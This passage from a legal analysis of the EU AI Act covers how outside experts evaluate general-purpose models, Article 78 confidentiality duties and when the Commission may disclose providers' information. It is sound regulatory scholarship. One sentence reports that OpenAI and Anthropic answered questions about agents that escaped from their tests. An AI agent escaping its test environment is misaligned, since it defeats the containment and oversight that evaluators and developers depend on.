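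The Commission added a duty to declare interests, which Uuk had found missing from the draft. It took the form of declaration from the scientific panel's rules. According to the preamble to those rules, panel members' declarations should be public. It is unclear from the procedural regulation whether declarations by experts from outside the panel should be public too.

Experts must promise to keep sensitive information confidential under Article 78, and they are also bound by the EU treaties' general duty of professional secrecy. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has or can use information security protocols, and the expert must maintain appropriate ones throughout. The regulation sets no minimum standard, so a professor with a university laptop and a specialist firm with a locked test room might both pass, depending on how strictly the Commission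 reads "appropriate". CCIA Europe had asked for a firm requirement and a rule on deleting data. The final text partly meets the second request by extending Article 78(2), which covers deletion, to the experts.

CCIA Europe also objects that the same expert may test several competing models. An expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission are now a factor in judging independence. This could help prevent one person from collecting the secrets of a whole industry, but it could also count experience against candidates in a field with few experienced people.

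Providers may send the Commission "reasoned observations" about an expert appointed to test their model. The Commission may end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert lacks the required qualities. (The rule cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, but the error is unlikely to matter.) It may also dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information. A dismissed expert loses access to the model but may still remember confidential details, such as parts of its code.

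Using outside experts is a reasonable trade-off if the Commission gives each of them no more access than the task requires. Someone who tests a model's knowledge of biology through an API does not need to see its weights. Under the regulation, the Commission decides case by case how much access each expert gets.

### Objecting before access begins

Providers have no general right to object before a test starts. The structured dialogue would be the natural place to raise concerns, but the Office can skip it. Providers can comment on experts only after the Commission has appointed them, and the regulation does not require the Commission to postpone the test while it considers the comments. The comments must also relate to the qualities that the Act requires of experts, mainly competence and independence from providers. Poor information security is a ground for dismissal but is not one of those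 qualities, so a provider worried about the security of an expert's laptop would have to write to the Commission informally, with no guarantee of a response.

A provider can ask for more time, as with a request for information under Article 91, or go to court. Because the request for access is a formal decision, it should be easier to challenge than a request for information. Starting a case does not suspend the decision unless the provider persuades a judge to do so, normally by showing that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. A provider ordered to hand over the weights would have a strong argument for suspension, since nobody can reliably recall a leaked copy, but one ordered to provide an API account would have a weak one.

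The regulation does not specify where testing takes place. Providers have no right to insist that testers work on company premises or machines, and no rule prohibits the Commission from copying weights. The text refers to "access to" weights, which testers can have without taking a copy, but the Commission sets the conditions of access and might try to demand a copy. BSA noted that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows companies to offer outside evaluators API access, on-site testing or secure hardware instead. The Commission did not include those alternatives in the regulation.

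In most cases a provider could argue convincingly that a copy was not "appropriate" because the same test could run on the provider's own computers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running it takes a cluster of expensive chips. The Commission would therefore also have a good practical reason to use the provider's cluster, unless it suspected the provider of tampering with the test.

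When testers receive data live through an API, the Commission decides the method and duration. CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave providers no chance to suggest a more secure method. Under a provision added to the final text, the Commission "may" first invite the provider to propose other methods.

### No known evaluation so far

As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not ordered an evaluation of any model by early December 2026. The best evidence is a spokesperson's statement about OpenAI and Anthropic, quoted by Stanciuc, that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so it had probably not tested either company's models. The statement does not cover other providers, and the Commission need not announce a test.

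The prospect of compulsory access may have had some effect before August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes an offer OpenAI made while the Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said that once the Office had its enforcement powers, it would ensure it got that access if needed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed in June to share Mythos, after months of requests. There were other pressures too, including alarm about the model's hacking abilities, so the approaching deadline is at most part of the explanation.

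Pisonero Hernández reported that in June the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has enough people to run a serious test of one model, but it also has to read reports and replies from dozens of companies.

McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts in 2027, subject to the budget. If these are the same posts, most of the new staff had not yet arrived in December. The new staff may carry out evaluations, among other tasks, and the Commission is looking for specialists in protecting model weights and in the computing behind AI. The Office probably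 needs both kinds of specialist before it can responsibly handle the most sensitive forms of access.

Applicants for jobs at the AI Office must be EU citizens. This rule, slow recruitment and pay far below what AI companies offer had already made hiring difficult in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Office can avoid some of these problems by using outside experts, since the scientific panel has members from Canada, the United States and China. But Christoph judged qualified independent evaluators to be even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

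The Office has also hired contractors through an AI safety tender, which the EU AI Act Newsletter valued at €9.08 million. The tender has six lots, five of which cover specific risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, broader harm to society, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI announced that it would lead the CBRN lot for three years, with work that includes assessing the most advanced models. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) describes the consultancy's role in the lot on harm to society.

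The field is small, and some people and organisations have more than one role in it. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel. SecureBio (2026), a partner in FAR.AI's consortium, earlier won a contract to develop biological tests for the US centre, then called CAISI. SecureBio's staff may have to keep confidential information from two governments separate, along with that of the companies whose models they test.

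A contractor that only designs tests does not need to see a provider's confidential information. To let the same contractor use access obtained under Article 92, the Commission would have to appoint it as an independent expert, with the checks and secrecy duties of that role. The AI Office is separately developing standards for evaluators that providers hire, but the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop on the subject expressly excluded experts that the Commission appoints.

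The clearest public sign of the Office's computing resources is the tender's sixth lot, which funds software and cloud support for testing models that act as agents. The tender's €9.08 million is spread over six lots, so it cannot pay for much of the hardware needed to run the largest models at scale. Testing through an API avoids this problem because the model runs on the provider's hardware. The Office is therefore unlikely, for now, to want its own copy of a model's weights.

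## What Article 78 requires of those who hold the information

The AI Office holds information that would be useful to a rival or a thief, even without a copy of anyone's model weights. Signatories to the Code of Practice send it their safety frameworks and model reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic have answered its questions about the agents that escaped from their tests. Article 78, the AI Act's confidentiality provision, governs how the Office and others must handle this material.

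### In force since August 2025

Article 113 of the AI Act sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but brings Article 78 forward to 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could demand documents or test models. Some annotated versions get this wrong, including artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, where a note gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article comes into force. The mistake is easy to make because the article's chapter mostly follows the general date, and the exception is two words in a list of other chapters.

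Article 78 covered whatever the Office obtained between August 2025 and August 2026, including documents that companies volunteered during that year of informal contact. Anyone who relied on the later date would wrongly conclude that the AI Act gave those documents no protection. At first, only the EU's general secrecy rules protected material that the Office obtained before August 2025, for instance while it was helping to draft the Code of Practice, but Article 78 arguably applies to anything the Office still held that month.

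The Digital Omnibus changed neither the duty nor its start date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text, amends Article 77 and then Article 95, with no amendments to the articles in between, and it does not change the point in Article 113 that contains the 2025 date. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, also shows Article 78 with its original wording.

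### Who owes the duty, and whom it protects

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, the national market surveillance authorities (which check that products on sale follow EU rules), the notified bodies (organisations that certify some high-risk AI products) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". It also binds the AI Office without naming it, because the Act treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

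The reference to "any other" person covers outside experts and contractors, and it could plausibly cover a cloud company that stores the Commission's files. The Act does not define "involved", so it is unclear, for instance, whether the duty applies to a member of the European Parliament who reads a confidential file while scrutinising the Office's work.

The duty applies to information "obtained in carrying out their tasks and activities". This includes the results of tests that the Office runs itself and documents that a provider hands over voluntarily, without a formal request.

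Article 78 lists five kinds of interest to protect. Only one belongs to the provider, and it covers intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, "including source code". The list does not mention model weights, but this should matter little because weights that a developer keeps secret will normally qualify as a trade secret.

The other interests are public: effective enforcement of the Act, public and national security, the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings, and classified information. They can justify secrecy even when the company has no secrets left to protect. If testers find a way to make a model with public weights explain how to produce a nerve agent, the method may not be anyone's trade secret, but public security is a good reason to keep it confidential. These interests can even justify keeping information from the provider, as when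 the Office has a company switch off its logs to hide the test questions from it.

*Recital 167* in the Act's preamble explains the duty as a way to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation of competent authorities". It does not mention companies' trust in their regulator. The omission has no legal effect, but it suggests that lawmakers were thinking mainly of officials in different countries who need to share files.

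### How the duty reaches general-purpose models

Article 78 belongs to a part of the Act that deals mostly with AI products, so lawmakers linked the chapter on general-purpose models to it. Article 53(7) places "any information or documentation obtained pursuant to this Article, including trade secrets" under Article 78, as the European Commission's online edition shows. This covers the technical file, which describes how the provider trained and tested the model. Article 55(3) uses the same words for information about models with systemic risk, including reports of serious incidents and descriptions of security measures.

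Both links refer only to information obtained under those two articles. A company's reply to a request for "additional information" under Article 91, or a test result under Article 92, may fall outside them. This gap has little effect because the Commission obtains both in carrying out its tasks, so Article 78(1) covers them directly.

Article 53(7) may also apply more broadly than lawmakers intended. Article 53 requires providers to give some documentation to businesses that build on their models, so those businesses also obtain it "pursuant to this Article". Read literally, this wording would apply Article 78 even to a small software firm that adds a chatbot to its website. Much of Article 78 makes no sense for such a firm, so a provider should put a confidentiality clause in its contract rather than rely on this reading.

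Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, as Taylor Wessing notes. It makes publication subject to the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information under EU and national law, but does not mention Article 78.

This qualification matters most before a model's release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, and it may learn this while the model is still in training. If the Commission added the model to its list straight away, it could reveal an unreleased product to the provider's competitors. Article 52(6) should allow it to wait until the launch. Leaving out a model already on sale would be much harder to justify, since people generally already know that a well-known model is powerful.

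### Asking only for what is "strictly necessary"

The Commission cannot leak information it never collects, so paragraph 2 of Article 78 begins by limiting what authorities may request to what is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk that "AI systems" pose and for exercising their powers.

The reference to "AI systems" is awkward because the Act distinguishes systems from models. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component that powers it. If every request had to concern the risk of a system, the Commission could never ask about a model on its own, and Article 91 would be nearly useless, which lawmakers cannot have intended. But if the limit does not apply to models at all, providers have only the weaker protection of Article 91, which allows the Commission to request information that is "necessary".

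A better reading is that the limit applies to models because it refers to the exercise of powers, which include those in Articles 91 and 92. The European Commission seems to accept that the paragraph is relevant to models, since its procedural regulation extends Article 78(2), with any necessary changes, to the independent experts who evaluate them. That extension would have little point if the paragraph covered only finished products.

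On this reading, providers can object to excessive demands more strongly than the rules on evaluations suggest. The procedural regulation requires access to a model to be "appropriate" to the aims of the evaluation. A provider asked for its source code could reply that Article 78(2) sets a stricter test, which an implementing regulation cannot relax. The Commission might answer that Article 78(2) limits requests for "data", and that testers with access to a model can use it without receiving a copy. That answer is reasonable when testers use an API, but weak when the Commission requests source code or weights.

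In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that Article 78 sets too high a threshold for regulators, while a company can often obstruct access by asserting that something is confidential. This overstates the problem for general-purpose models. "Strictly necessary" limits what an authority may request, but nothing in Article 78 lets a company refuse a valid request because the answer is secret.

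Gauci is more persuasive about what Article 78 leaves out. The article has no procedure for settling confidentiality disputes and does not provide for a secure place for officials to examine sensitive material. Gauci proposed secure facilities for studying algorithms and a 30-day limit for companies to substantiate their secrecy claims. The Commission can now set a time limit for such claims under its procedural regulation, but the regulation does not fix the number of days, and the rule is part of the procedure for cases that may end in a fine.

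Article 78 also does not specify who decides whether a document contains a trade secret. Gauci cites *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the competent authority or a court must decide, not the company alone. The case concerned a credit score and arose under data protection law, but the Court is unlikely to give AI companies more freedom to judge their own claims.

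### Security and deletion

Authorities must put in place "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" for the information they obtain. Article 78 sets no technical standard, so the Commission's detailed requirements come from Regulation 2023/2841, a cybersecurity law for the EU's own institutions. Each institution must have a framework for managing cyber risks and must assess how mature its defences are at least every two years. It must send an early warning to CERT-EU, the institutions' shared cybersecurity service, within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A board drawn from the institutions monitors compliance and can issue warnings, but it cannot impose fines.

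These rules apply to the whole Commission, including its payroll systems, and contain no instructions for protecting model weights that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal. The Commission could treat such material as EU classified information, which has much stricter handling rules. But classification depends on harm to the interests of the EU or its member states, so commercial harm to one company would not be enough. A detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks might qualify, but a list of the company's training data probably would not.

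Article 78 does not require the Commission to tell a provider that someone has stolen its files. This is a serious omission because the provider is often best able to limit the damage, for instance by closing a security hole that the stolen files describe.

The same paragraph requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose, but it sets no deadline. The Commission can sometimes impose a fine as late as ten years after a breach ends. Even after it finishes checking a provider's compliance, it could plausibly argue for keeping the documents it requested as evidence until then, or longer if the provider goes to court.

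Deletion must also follow "applicable Union or national law", which includes the EU's rules on archives. These require the institutions to preserve records of historical value and generally open them to the public after 30 years, with exceptions for commercial interests. A description of how a company trained a model in 2026 will probably be worthless by 2056, but a report on how to get round safeguards against biological weapons may still be useful.

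A duty to review each file every year or two, and to confirm deletion to the provider in writing, would have been more useful than a fixed deadline for deletion, which might force the Commission to destroy evidence in the middle of a case. A provider can ask for confirmation, but Article 78 gives it no right to receive any.

The deletion rule ties information to the purpose for which an authority obtained it, but Article 78 does not expressly prohibit using the information for something else before it is deleted. The Digital Omnibus introduced such a prohibition for some AI systems that the Office supervises, mainly those built by the same company as the underlying model. Under the new Article 75a, information that the Office collects about these systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation".

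That rule does not extend to requests and tests under Articles 91 and 92. A company may therefore have an explicit guarantee for documents about its chatbot but only an implied one for documents about the model inside it. The difference could matter because the Commission department that contains the AI Office also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Staff investigating a platform might want to see a file about the safeguards of a model the platform uses.

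### Sharing with other authorities

Paragraph 3 of Article 78 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission, mainly about high-risk AI in policing, border control, immigration and asylum. If disclosing this information would endanger security, an authority must first consult the national authority that supplied it and the body that uses the system. The authority does not have to consult the company that developed the model, even if the file contains that company's secrets.

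Providers also have no general right under Article 78 to object when the Commission shares their documents with a national authority. Under Article 53, the technical file is expressly intended for national authorities as well as the AI Office. Every authority that receives a copy must keep it confidential, but each additional copy increases the risk of theft, and authorities in all 27 member states could receive one.

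Under paragraph 4, the duty does not affect the exchange of information between authorities or "the dissemination of warnings". This is sensible. If the imaginary report on banking software described a flaw that thieves could exploit at once, the Commission could warn banks about it, usually without revealing how the model found it. Paragraph 4 also preserves any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law.

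Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of a country outside the EU where this is necessary and complies with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees an adequate level of protection. Again, the provider has no right to be consulted.

The word "regulatory" complicates cooperation with the US and UK, because neither the US centre nor AISI is a regulator. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted later in 2024 to regulate the security of digital products, has a very similar clause. But the version reproduced by Springlex (2024) refers to "relevant authorities", which would more easily include a testing institute. A court could infer from this difference that the AI Act's clause is narrower.

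The Commission might respond that the US centre is part of the Commerce Department, which regulates some things, such as exports. That argument would be harder to make for AISI. The simplest way round the problem is to ask the provider for permission to share, or to have the provider send the document to each government directly. The three bodies can also discuss testing methods that reveal nothing confidential.

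### The exception for trade secrets

The protection of trade secrets in Article 78 does not apply "in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. The directive requires member states to let companies sue people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their trade secrets, and its Article 5 lists four situations in which a court must dismiss such a claim.

| Situation in Article 5 | Example |
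|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and information, including the media | A newspaper publishes part of a leaked test report showing that a popular chatbot encourages self-harm |
| Revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the public interest | A contractor discovers that a provider falsified its safety results and tells the authorities |
| Workers informing their representatives, where the representatives need the information for their role | An employee of a testing firm shows staff representatives the violent material that testers have to read |
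| Protecting a legitimate interest recognised by EU or national law | An expert accused of leaking source code shows a court confidential access records to prove otherwise |

The exception is a poor fit for Article 78. Lawmakers wrote it as a defence for people sued by a company, whereas Article 78 mainly governs what public authorities may do with information they hold. Unlike a newspaper, the Commission does not need freedom of expression to publish a provider's files. According to the directive's preamble, the directive should not release public authorities from their duties of confidentiality. A court is therefore unlikely to read the exception as allowing officials to disclose trade secrets whenever they think it would serve the public.

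The exception for exposing misconduct is more useful to individuals who learn a company's secrets while working on an evaluation, but it lifts only the protection of trade secrets. A contractor who exposed a provider's misconduct by publishing instructions for a cyberattack would still be responsible for endangering public security.

Lawmakers probably took the exception from a standard template, since the Cyber Resilience Act uses the same wording (Better Regulation, *Article 63 Confidentiality*, 2024).

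### "Respect" and the rules for officials

Article 78 requires people to "respect the confidentiality" of information in a way that protects the listed interests, rather than simply forbidding disclosure. A flat ban is easier to enforce, because the only question is whether someone disclosed the information. Under Article 78, an official who showed part of a file to an outsider could argue that the listed interests were still protected.

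The verb "respect" has the advantage of covering carelessness as well as disclosure. An official who leaves a laptop on a train has plainly failed to respect the confidentiality of the information on it, even if nothing has been disclosed. The Cyber Resilience Act uses the same verb, so the choice was probably deliberate.

The European Commission's procedural regulation provides that the Commission "shall not" disclose business secrets, subject to exceptions. But this rule covers information obtained for proceedings that the Commission has formally opened to consider a fine. It does not clearly cover the replies to the Commission's August 2026 requests, which were sent before it had opened any proceedings.

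For officials, Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union supplies most of what Article 78 leaves out. It forbids members of EU institutions and committees, officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, "in particular information about undertakings, their business relations or their cost components". The duty continues after they leave, which Article 78 does not address. The procedural regulation extends Article 339 to the independent experts who evaluate models, but other contractors are bound by Article 78 and their contracts.

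The treaty does not define professional secrecy, but in *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, set three conditions for information to qualify. Only a limited number of people may know the information, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm to the person who provided it or to someone else, and the interest in keeping it secret must objectively deserve protection. An unpublished description of how a company trained its model would normally meet these conditions, but a merely embarrassing memo might not. The courts have also shown little sympathy for companies that want to hide details of their own unlawful conduct.

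The EU's Staff Regulations, the employment rules for its officials, add penalties for individuals. They prohibit officials from disclosing information received in the line of duty without authorisation, unless it is already public, and this duty too continues after the official leaves. Penalties range from a written warning to dismissal, and a former official can temporarily lose part of their pension. Similar rules apply to temporary and contract staff.

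Officials must also tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work over the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. For example, the AI Office could try to stop an official who had studied one company's training methods from moving straight to a competitor. The procedural regulation imposes no such waiting period on outside experts.

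The Staff Regulations protect whistleblowers more narrowly than the Trade Secrets Directive does. They protect officials who report serious wrongdoing to their superiors or the EU's anti-fraud office and, under certain conditions, to bodies such as the European Parliament or the European Ombudsman. They do not give the same protection to officials who go to the press. Someone at the AI Office who believed the Commission was hiding a dangerous finding would take a considerable risk by relying on the exception in Article 78.

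### No fine for the authorities

The AI Act sets no fine for an authority that breaches Article 78. The fines in Article 101 apply only to providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 99 requires member states to set penalties for "operators", which include companies and others who make, sell or use AI products. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy at the EU institutions, can fine those institutions under Article 100, but only over AI systems they provide or use.

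If a thief takes the weights of a model with systemic risk from a provider with inadequate security, the Commission can fine the provider. But nobody can fine the Commission under the AI Act if the thief takes a copy from it instead, and the provider would have to seek compensation in the EU courts.

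## When information held by the AI Office can be disclosed

The Commission may lawfully release a provider's information to a company facing a fine or to a member of the public. A provider can usually object to the release of a document it wrote, but it must act quickly and give specific reasons. Separately, Article 78 allows information exchanges with some foreign regulators and contains a narrow exception for exposing misconduct.

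### Evidence in a case that may end in a fine

Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, a company facing proceedings can see the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The company may reply to those findings in up to 50 pages, plus annexes.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, if it provisionally finds that the provider has broken the AI Act. The regulation gives the provider no access to the file at that stage, although such an order could cost it more than a fine.

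Much of the file will be the accused company's own documents, which raise no problem. But the file may also hold papers from a business that complained, an outside tester or a rival. Suppose the Commission used one company's report on flaws in banking software to argue that another company's tests were too weak. The accused company would need to know the report's contents, but the company that wrote it would not want a competitor to read it.

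The Commission can require the author to identify the secret parts. It can also set a deadline for the author to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. In the banking report, the author might leave the main conclusion visible, black out the test method and label the gap "two pages on how the model searched for flaws". If the author misses the deadline, the Commission "may consider" that the information is not confidential, but it does not have to. Article 78 still protects trade secrets, so the Commission would have weak grounds for releasing source code merely because the paperwork was late.

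The accused company receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with these redactions. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom it must name in advance, can normally read the entire file unredacted on terms the Commission sets. They may not tell their client what the redacted passages contain, and may use the documents only for that case or related ones under the AI Act. The Commission can send them the files electronically or require them to read the files at its premises.

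Competition lawyers call this arrangement a confidentiality ring. Gauci pointed to such rings as a model a year before the Commission adopted the regulation. They are a sensible compromise because a lawyer can check whether the evidence supports the accusation without the client's engineers learning how a rival trains its models.

Confidentiality is most at risk with the technical experts, as it is with the Commission's own testers. An expert who has read a rival's documents may later take a job with the accused company or another firm in the same market. If they do so during the investigation or within three years after it, they must inform the Commission, confirm that they no longer have access to the documents and promise not to disclose what they read. The regulation does not forbid the move, but it is still stricter than the rules for the Commission's testers, who have no similar duty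 to report a new job.

The Commission can withhold a document even from the ring if the likely harm to its author outweighs its value to the defence. Model weights would be an obvious candidate. Members of the ring have one week after gaining access to request a redacted copy of a further document for their client, or to ask for more people to join the ring. The Commission may agree only if this is indispensable to the defence. If a ring would cause disproportionate delay, the Commission can give the company redacted documents instead.

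A business that complained about the provider gets no access to the file. All it may do is comment before the Commission closes a case that began with its complaint.

### Disclosure over the author's objection

The Commission may decide that a passage is not really confidential, or that there is an "overriding interest" in disclosing it. It must then tell whoever claimed confidentiality, who has one week to object. If they don't object, the Commission can disclose the passage. If they do, it may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least a week after it notifies them of the decision. A company that objects on the last day therefore has at least two weeks between the first notice and disclosure.

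In competition cases, an independent hearing officer within the Commission rules on disputes of this kind. The procedural regulation does not provide for one, so the Commission both builds the case against one company and decides which of another company's secrets it needs to reveal. This is a poor arrangement, even though companies can go to court afterwards.

The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel or national authorities. But the regulation says this does not prevent the Commission from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". That sentence comes from competition law, where the Commission may reveal even a genuine business secret if it cannot otherwise prove its case. The Commission is likely to claim the same freedom under this regulation.

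### Earlier replies and voluntary documents

The regulation's ban on disclosing business secrets covers only material obtained for opened proceedings, so replies to the Commission's earlier requests are protected mainly by Article 78 and officials' secrecy duties. If the Commission later opened a case, it could add those replies to the file. The confidentiality ring could then read them, because its access extends to "all documents" in the file, whatever their date. The rules on justifying secrecy claims and on the one-week notice do not mention when the Commission obtained a document, so a provider could reasonably insist that they apply to an earlier reply. Marking the secret passages when first sending the reply would be safer still.

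Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for opened proceedings is taken to agree that the Commission may grant access to them as part of the file. This is not consent to publication, and the author can still ask for redactions. The AI Office prefers informal talks to formal requests, but once a case has begun, this rule gives companies a reason to wait for a formal request under Article 91, because a company that answers under threat of a fine is not supplying documents voluntarily.

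The rule could have more serious consequences for an individual. An engineer who sends the Commission an internal memo during a case against their employer may not realise that the employer's lawyers could read it. The Commission can redact details that identify the engineer or withhold the memo, but if only four people received it, the employer may be able to identify the source even from a redacted copy.

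### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 is the EU's freedom-of-information law. It allows any EU citizen, and any person or company based in a member state, to request documents from the Commission without giving a reason. A rival AI company could therefore apply through an Irish subsidiary. Under the European Commission's (2024) detailed rules for such requests, the provider cannot find out who is asking. Whatever the Commission releases to one applicant becomes available to everyone, normally online.

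Article 78 does not exempt the AI Office's documents from this law, so the Commission can refuse a request only under one of the law's exceptions. The most relevant exceptions protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, and the purpose of investigations. Neither applies if there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The exception for public security has no such override, so the Commission could withhold the part of a test report that explained how to make a nerve agent, however strong the public interest in releasing it.

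According to the European Commission's *Report on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2026), the Commission received 6,434 requests for access to documents in 2025. About 360 of them went to the department that contains the AI Office. Across the Commission, officials refused access to 23% of the requested documents, released 49% in part and released 28% in full. Applicants who asked for a review obtained at least some further access in about two-thirds of cases. These figures cover every subject from farming to migration, so they do not reliably predict the outcome of a request for an AI company's files.

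### When the Commission may presume secrecy

The Commission must normally read each document and explain what harm its release would do. But for some kinds of file, the EU courts allow the Commission to presume that disclosure would cause harm. The applicant then has to show that a particular document falls outside the presumption or that an overriding public interest requires its release, which is hard to do without having seen the document.

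*Commission v Éditions Odile Jacob* (C-404/10 P) is a leading example. Odile Jacob, a French publisher, wanted the Commission's papers on a takeover by its rival Lagardère, partly to use in lawsuits against the Commission's approval of the deal. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that the Commission could presume that releasing papers it had exchanged with the companies would harm the companies' commercial interests and its own merger investigations. The presumption could continue after the investigation ended, since companies might be less frank if they expected their papers to become public.

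The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* notes that such files all come from procedures whose special rules give outsiders no right to see the file, and in which the Commission has a duty of confidentiality. Those rules would mean little if anyone could get the same papers through a public request. The courts have applied this reasoning to mergers, state aid and fraud investigations, among others. In 2025, for example, the EU General Court dismissed a challenge by the packaging company Huhtamaki after the Commission had refused it documents from a state aid file.

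The AI Act has both of these features, at least once a case is open. The Commission's 2024 rules also extend the presumption to files under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on large technology companies, and to "comparable administrative procedures". The rules do not mention the AI Act, but the Commission will probably argue that the Act's procedures are comparable.

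However, internal rules cannot expand the exceptions that lawmakers wrote. *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, by the campaign group Privacy International, points out that no court had recognised a presumption for the two technology laws when the Commission adopted its list. But an internal briefing note had described the list as codifying existing case law. Access Info's *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules* (2025) announced a case asking the General Court to annul several of the new provisions.

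In *Batchelor v Commission*, the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)* (2026) upheld the Commission's refusal to release internal Digital Markets Act papers about ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The court's reason was that release could have weakened the Commission's defence in a pending lawsuit by ByteDance. The judges did not decide whether the exception for investigations applied, so the case did not settle that part of the question. If an AI provider challenged a fine in court, the Commission could use the same argument about its defence to withhold its own papers about the case until the lawsuit ended.

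*Batchelor* also makes the public-interest override look difficult to use. The applicant argued that people needed to understand how the Commission was applying an important new law. The court treated other companies' curiosity as a private interest and said that general appeals to transparency were not enough. An applicant must explain how releasing the requested documents would serve a specific public interest. Someone asking for the banking report would have a stronger case arguing that banks need one of its findings to protect their customers than arguing that the public deserves to know about AI.

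### The dispute over X's risk report

The closest recent parallel to an AI safety report is the first annual risk assessment that the social media platform X sent the Commission under the Digital Services Act in September 2023. A journalist asked for a copy two weeks later. The Commission refused, eventually relying on a general presumption of secrecy, and never examined the report passage by passage to see what it could release. X published a redacted version in November 2024.

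The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, found in her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) that the Commission's refusal to release X's report was maladministration. The law requires platforms to publish these reports, so X could not expect the whole report to stay secret. The Commission had argued that releasing parts of such reports would damage trust between it and the platforms. Anjinho found this unlikely, since platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and face fines if they refuse. The Commission had already rejected her recommendation that it assess the report individually, and an ombudsman cannot force it to do so.

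Her main argument would be weaker for AI safety reports, because the AI Act does not require providers to publish them, and signatories to the Code of Practice commit only to publishing summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Her reply about trust applies well to anything the Commission can demand under Article 91, but not to information that a company could lawfully have withheld.

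People could also request records of the AI Office's informal talks with providers. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to minutes of meetings* describes a request for the Commission's exchanges with a platform under investigation. The Commission released six of the seven documents it found but withheld minutes of its meetings with the company. It would probably also withhold minutes in which a provider explained its security arrangements.

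### When the company has to prove harm

An institution may presume that a document is secret, but a company cannot require it to do so. In case C-175/18 P, the drug company PTC Therapeutics challenged the European Medicines Agency's plan to release a clinical study report, with parts redacted, to someone who had requested it. PTC argued that the entire report was presumptively secret. The judges held that the agency could examine the report individually instead of applying the presumption (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents*, 2020).

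PTC then had to show specific harm, and failed because it had not told the agency which passages would damage its business or how a competitor could misuse them. A general warning about misuse was not enough, and explanations that a company gives only after the decision come too late. The agency's own redactions still remained, and according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, they covered batch numbers, materials and equipment, and details of how the company measured concentrations of the drug.

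In both *Odile Jacob* and *PTC*, the judges sided with the EU body that held the documents, so the rulings are consistent even though they seem to point in opposite directions. A provider's position is therefore strong while the Commission wants to keep its file secret, but much weaker if the Commission changes its mind. Companies sometimes succeed in protecting technical information. Chambers' *Technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed on request* reports that the General Court put BioNTech's commercial interests ahead of access to data on its COVID-19 vaccine, but an appeal is pending.

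For the banking report, a useful objection would identify the pages that describe the test method, explain that no competitor has published a similar method, and estimate how much work a competitor would save by copying it. The Commission normally consults a document's author before releasing it, but may allow as little as five working days for a reply. That deadline is much easier to meet if the provider has already written these reasons down.

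This right to be consulted does not cover reports that the AI Office or its contractor writes after testing a model. The rules on public requests define the "third party" to consult as the author of the document, and the provider is not the author of such a report, even if it reveals how the model's safeguards fail. The Commission would still have to consider the exceptions, but it could do so without hearing from the provider, which knows most about the possible harm.

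### Breaches at the Commission

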